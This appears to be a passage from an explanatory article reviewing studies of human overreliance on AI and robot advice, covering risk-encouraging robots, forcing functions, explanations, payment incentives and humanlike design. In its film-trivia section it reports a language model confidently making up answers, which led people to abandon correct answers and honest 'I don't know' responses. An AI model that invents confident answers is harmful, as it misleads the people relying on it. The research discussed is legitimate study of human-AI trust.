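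The paper's main result is that the robot persuaded 75% of students "to perform beyond their expected capacity". The researchers had estimated from the earlier test how well each student should do. For 30 of the 40 students, the final answers differed from that estimate by more than chance would easily explain, and were better where the robot was right and worse where it was wrong. The 75% refers to these 30 students, while 39 of the 40 changed an answer.

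González-Oliveras and colleagues also write that 30 students aligned with the robot's wrong answer on both questions. This figure overstates the robot's influence. Students ended up with its wrong answer 69 times, but in 35 of those cases they had chosen that answer before the robot spoke.

Students with more experience with chatbots were more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers (p = 0.038). But the researchers compared students on more than 20 questionnaire items, so one or two p-values this low would probably appear by chance.

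### A robot that urged people to gamble

The circuit robot helped because it was mostly right. A robot that pushes people in only one direction can also help if they were already erring in the opposite direction.

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 students pump up 30 balloons each on a computer screen. Every pump added a penny to the balloon's value, and students could cash in at any time, but they lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. Sixty students played alone. Another 60 played beside a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then kept quiet. For the rest, Pepper also commented when a balloon burst or when a student stopped before 50 pumps, for example by asking "Why did you stop pumping?"

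Students whom the robot encouraged pumped 23% more than those who played alone, burst 38% more balloons and earned 20% more money. The silent robot made no clear difference, so the effect came from the encouragement rather than the robot's presence. A written message on the screen might have worked just as well, but no group got one.

(The statistical test for pumps probably overstates the certainty, because it allows for too little variation between players. The test for earnings is more cautious, and chance would not easily explain that difference either, with p = 0.02.)

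The odds explain why taking more risks paid off. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so the chance that it survived n pumps was (128 − n)/128. A player who always planned to stop after n pumps could expect, per balloon:

average winnings = n × (128 − n)/128 pence

Expected earnings are 23 pence for 30 pumps and about 26 pence for 37. They peak at 32 pence for 64 pumps and then fall. Someone who stops at 30 is therefore too cautious. The robot stopped complaining about early stops at 50 pumps, which is still below the best number.

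The same robot would have cost people money if the balloons had burst sooner. If every balloon had burst by the 64th pump, the best place to stop would have been 32, and a player who went from 30 pumps to 50 would have cut her average winnings from about 16 pence to 11. The robot's lines were scripted, so it would still have urged her to keep pumping.

Hanoch and colleagues also found that after a balloon burst, people who played alone typically pumped the next one about a fifth less, while those with the encouraging robot did not cut back. The researchers conclude that the robot's encouragement seemed to override people's own experience. But each burst point was random, so the experience of one burst was a poor guide to the next balloon. Students with the silent robot did not clearly cut back either, which suggests that encouragement was not the only reason.

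In *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, 56 people played a baseline round of the balloon game and then a round with a robot's help. How far they inflated the balloons changed clearly between the rounds, but practice alone could explain the change.

### Wrong answers about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested advice that was almost never right. These are the five experiments, with 3,132 people, that TecnoAndroid compared with the study of analysts. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5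 Flash, would make up an answer.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, people who saw the advice automatically declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without it.

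Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the groups that earned nothing extra for being right. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the groups paid for accuracy, where it rose from 38 to 74.

The AI led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, and to some they would otherwise have got right. In the fourth experiment, people without the AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With it, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Of the 47 extra wrong answers per hundred questions, about 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer.

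Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a correct answer. Wrong answers also carried no penalty in the first two experiments, so participants had little reason to decline.

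This was overreliance, but it doesn't show that people were foolish to trust the AI. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers just as much. If it does, giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know" would often serve people well.

### What scepticism costs

People in the film experiments would have done better if they had ignored the AI, but making people less likely to follow machines can also lead them to reject good advice.

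Suppose a warning makes the person in the invented example more sceptical, so that she is right 55% of the time after wrong advice instead of 40%, but only 90% of the time after correct advice instead of 95%. Her accuracy becomes 0.55 + 0.35a. If the machine is right half the time, the warning raises her accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%. If it is right 90% of the time, the warning lowers her accuracy from 89.5% to 86.5%. The warning helps only when the machine is right less than 75% of the time.

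A test that uses only wrong advice can't reveal this drawback, so any remedy that discourages people from following the machine will look like a success.

### Answering first

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think instead of automatically accepting the AI's answer. Another is to delay the AI's explanation.

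In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos start from the idea that people rarely analyse each suggestion an AI makes and instead develop general rules about when to follow it. They designed three forcing functions, which reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations.

They also had drawbacks. People tended to do better with the systems they liked and trusted less. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, benefited more than others. Such features may therefore do least for the people most inclined to accept whatever the machine suggests.

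The more serious drawback is that the forcing functions also made people rely less on the AI's correct predictions, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). These people did not differ significantly from those who had no AI at all. Perhaps the forcing functions made people more sceptical in general rather than better at spotting mistakes. In Buçinca and colleagues' terms, people would then have replaced one general rule with another.

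Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant test in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The interventions worked particularly badly for participants with a low need for cognition. Most of the analysts who had stated a view before their agent disagreed also reversed it, though nobody had required them to commit to one.

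Even when answering first makes people more independent, it helps only if they would otherwise rely too much on the advice. The doctors who worked with GPT-4, for example, had little to gain from resisting it, because GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors working without it.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation could do better than a warning because it might help people tell good advice from bad, but checking it takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. If checking an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to do it. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

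Partial explanations are a compromise between explaining a suggestion and forcing people to think for themselves, since people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions have worked better than no explanation but less well than complete solutions. That makes sense if effort keeps people from checking suggestions, because a complete solution is easier to check.

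An explanation can also make advice more persuasive without making it more useful. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. The researchers labelled two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". Participants first guessed all 12 prices alone, then revised each guess after seeing an AI's prediction.

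Half of the participants, roughly, got an AI that used all six features. The others got one that used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate, but the first had more to offer. Guo and colleagues define what an AI's predictions can add to a person's guesses as follows:

added value = R(guesses and predictions) − R(guesses)

R is the best result a perfectly rational decision-maker could expect from that information. An accurate AI adds nothing if it only repeats what people already know. By this measure, the AI that could interpret the disguised features could add about twice as much as the other one.

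One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second also saw a standard explanation, from a method called SHAP, of how many dollars each feature added to or took off the predicted price. A third saw the same explanation with highlights on the features that gave the AI a lot of information people tended to miss.

| Features the AI used | Explanation | Fall in people's average error (percentage points) | Average gap between final guess and prediction, as a share of the house's price |
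|---|---|---|---|
| All six | None | 6.0 | 22.6% |
| All six | Standard | 5.9 | 21.1% |
| All six | Standard with highlights | 6.9 | 30.3% |
| The four clear ones | None | 6.3 | 25.9% |
| The four clear ones | Standard | 6.2 | 20.3% |
| The four clear ones | Standard with highlights | 5.3 | 20.6% |

With both AIs, people who saw the standard explanation ended up closer to the prediction than people who saw none. Guo and colleagues call this anchoring on the AI. The prediction was informative, so moving towards it was not in itself a mistake. But the explanation did not make people more accurate, so it doesn't seem to have helped them use the AI better.

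The highlights worked as intended for the AI that used all six features. People's errors fell by about a percentage point more than with the standard explanation (p = 0.002), and on average their guesses stayed further from the AI's prediction. With the other AI, the highlights did not counteract the pull toward its prediction, and errors fell by about a point less than with the standard explanation. That AI's highlights could only mark features that people already understood, so they may have distracted them.

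The experiment's evidence is stronger for the improvement in accuracy and weakest for anchoring, because the researchers report no significance test for anchoring. A few guesses far from the prediction also seem to have raised the average to 30.3% in the group that saw the highlights. Three-quarters of that group's guesses differed from the prediction by no more than 25.3% of the house's price, almost the same as in the group without an explanation (25.8%). The typical person who saw the highlights was therefore probably not much more independent of the prediction.

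### Paying for accuracy

Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the wheel of fortune's influence on their estimates. Paying for accuracy helped somewhat in the film experiments, perhaps because people could avoid the AI's influence in an obvious way, by no longer asking it.

In three of the five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues gave some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer.

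| Experiment | Right with AI: unpaid → paid | Declined with AI: unpaid → paid | Right without AI: unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% |
| Reminder with every question | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% |
| Reminder, and AI advice shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% |

In every version, payment helped people who had the AI, but they still did much worse than people without it. (According to one sentence in the paper, payment improved accuracy in the last experiment when the AI was unavailable, but the figures show the reverse.) When consulting the AI was optional, paid participants did so slightly less often. In the experiment with reminders, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants.

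Payment and the AI seemed to have separate effects on how often people declined, and the AI's effect was much larger. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment, but they found no sign that it did.

The payment rule may explain why so few people declined. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 even when money was at stake. If they meant that as a probability, they expected to gain almost 5 cents on an average answer. Payment gives people a reason to decline when they have doubts, but it can't help much if the AI has removed them.

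This remedy may also lead people to miss good advice. The AI in these experiments was nearly always wrong, so consulting it less could only help. With a reliable AI, people who wanted the money might have consulted it more, which would be ideal, or they might have become warier of it and missed some correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this. They note that the payments were small, and that larger rewards or a risk to someone's reputation might have a bigger effect.

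### Changing the machine's manner

Designers can also change how human a machine seems. Sidney Scott-Sharoni's experiments suggest that a friendly, humanlike machine is safer than a plainer one, although one might expect people to trust it too much.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less they changed their answers. In the second, an AI voice gave its opinion on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People again liked the humanlike version better but went along with the robotic one more.

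The third was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. People with a humanlike partner became less cooperative over time, while those with a robotic partner cooperated at a steady rate. In the last, a simulation of a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

Georgia Tech attributes this pattern to automation bias, in which people assume that machines are more objective than humans. If so, a machine that seems human loses some of this advantage.

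Making a machine less humanlike therefore helps when people follow it too little. Georgia Tech gives the example of a robotic guide dog, whose owner needs to follow its signals. Where people already follow too much, the same change could make things worse. A more humanlike machine might reduce overreliance, but people would presumably follow less of its good advice too, since a friendly voice doesn't show which answers are wrong. Georgia Tech's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it isn't clear how large any of these effects would be.

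Other research doesn't show a consistent pattern. Haring and colleagues found no clear difference between their disguised Roomba and more humanlike robots. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), robots advised people on whether the figures in a simulation were enemy fighters or civilians. People trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effects of humanlike design on trust and engagement differed around the world, so a manner that makes people more careful in one country may not do so in another.

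### A machine that sounds unsure

A machine could instead sound confident only when its advice is likely to be right, which would help people decide when to follow it.

González-Oliveras and colleagues tested part of this idea. On four of the six questions their robot got right, it sounded certain with some students, neutral with others and uncertain with the rest. The uncertain robot spoke more slowly, paused, tilted its head and said things like "I might be wrong". When students disagreed with the robot on these questions, they switched to its answer 94% of the time if it sounded certain, 83% if neutral and 71% if uncertain.

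The robot was right in all of these cases, so sounding uncertain only made students reject good advice. The evidence for this effect is also weaker than the percentages suggest, because the counts are small (17 of 18 disagreements with the certain robot and 10 of 14 with the uncertain one). A simple comparison of those counts suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. The researchers' model, which adjusts for students' ability and the difficulty of the questions, puts that probability much lower (p = 0.001).

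The robot always sounded neutral on the two questions it got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether sounding uncertain would have protected anyone. If sounding uncertain had reduced switching by 11 percentage points, as it did on the other questions, students would have adopted the robot's wrong answer in roughly 29 of their 45 disagreements instead of 34. The robot would also have needed a way to identify which of its answers were doubtful.
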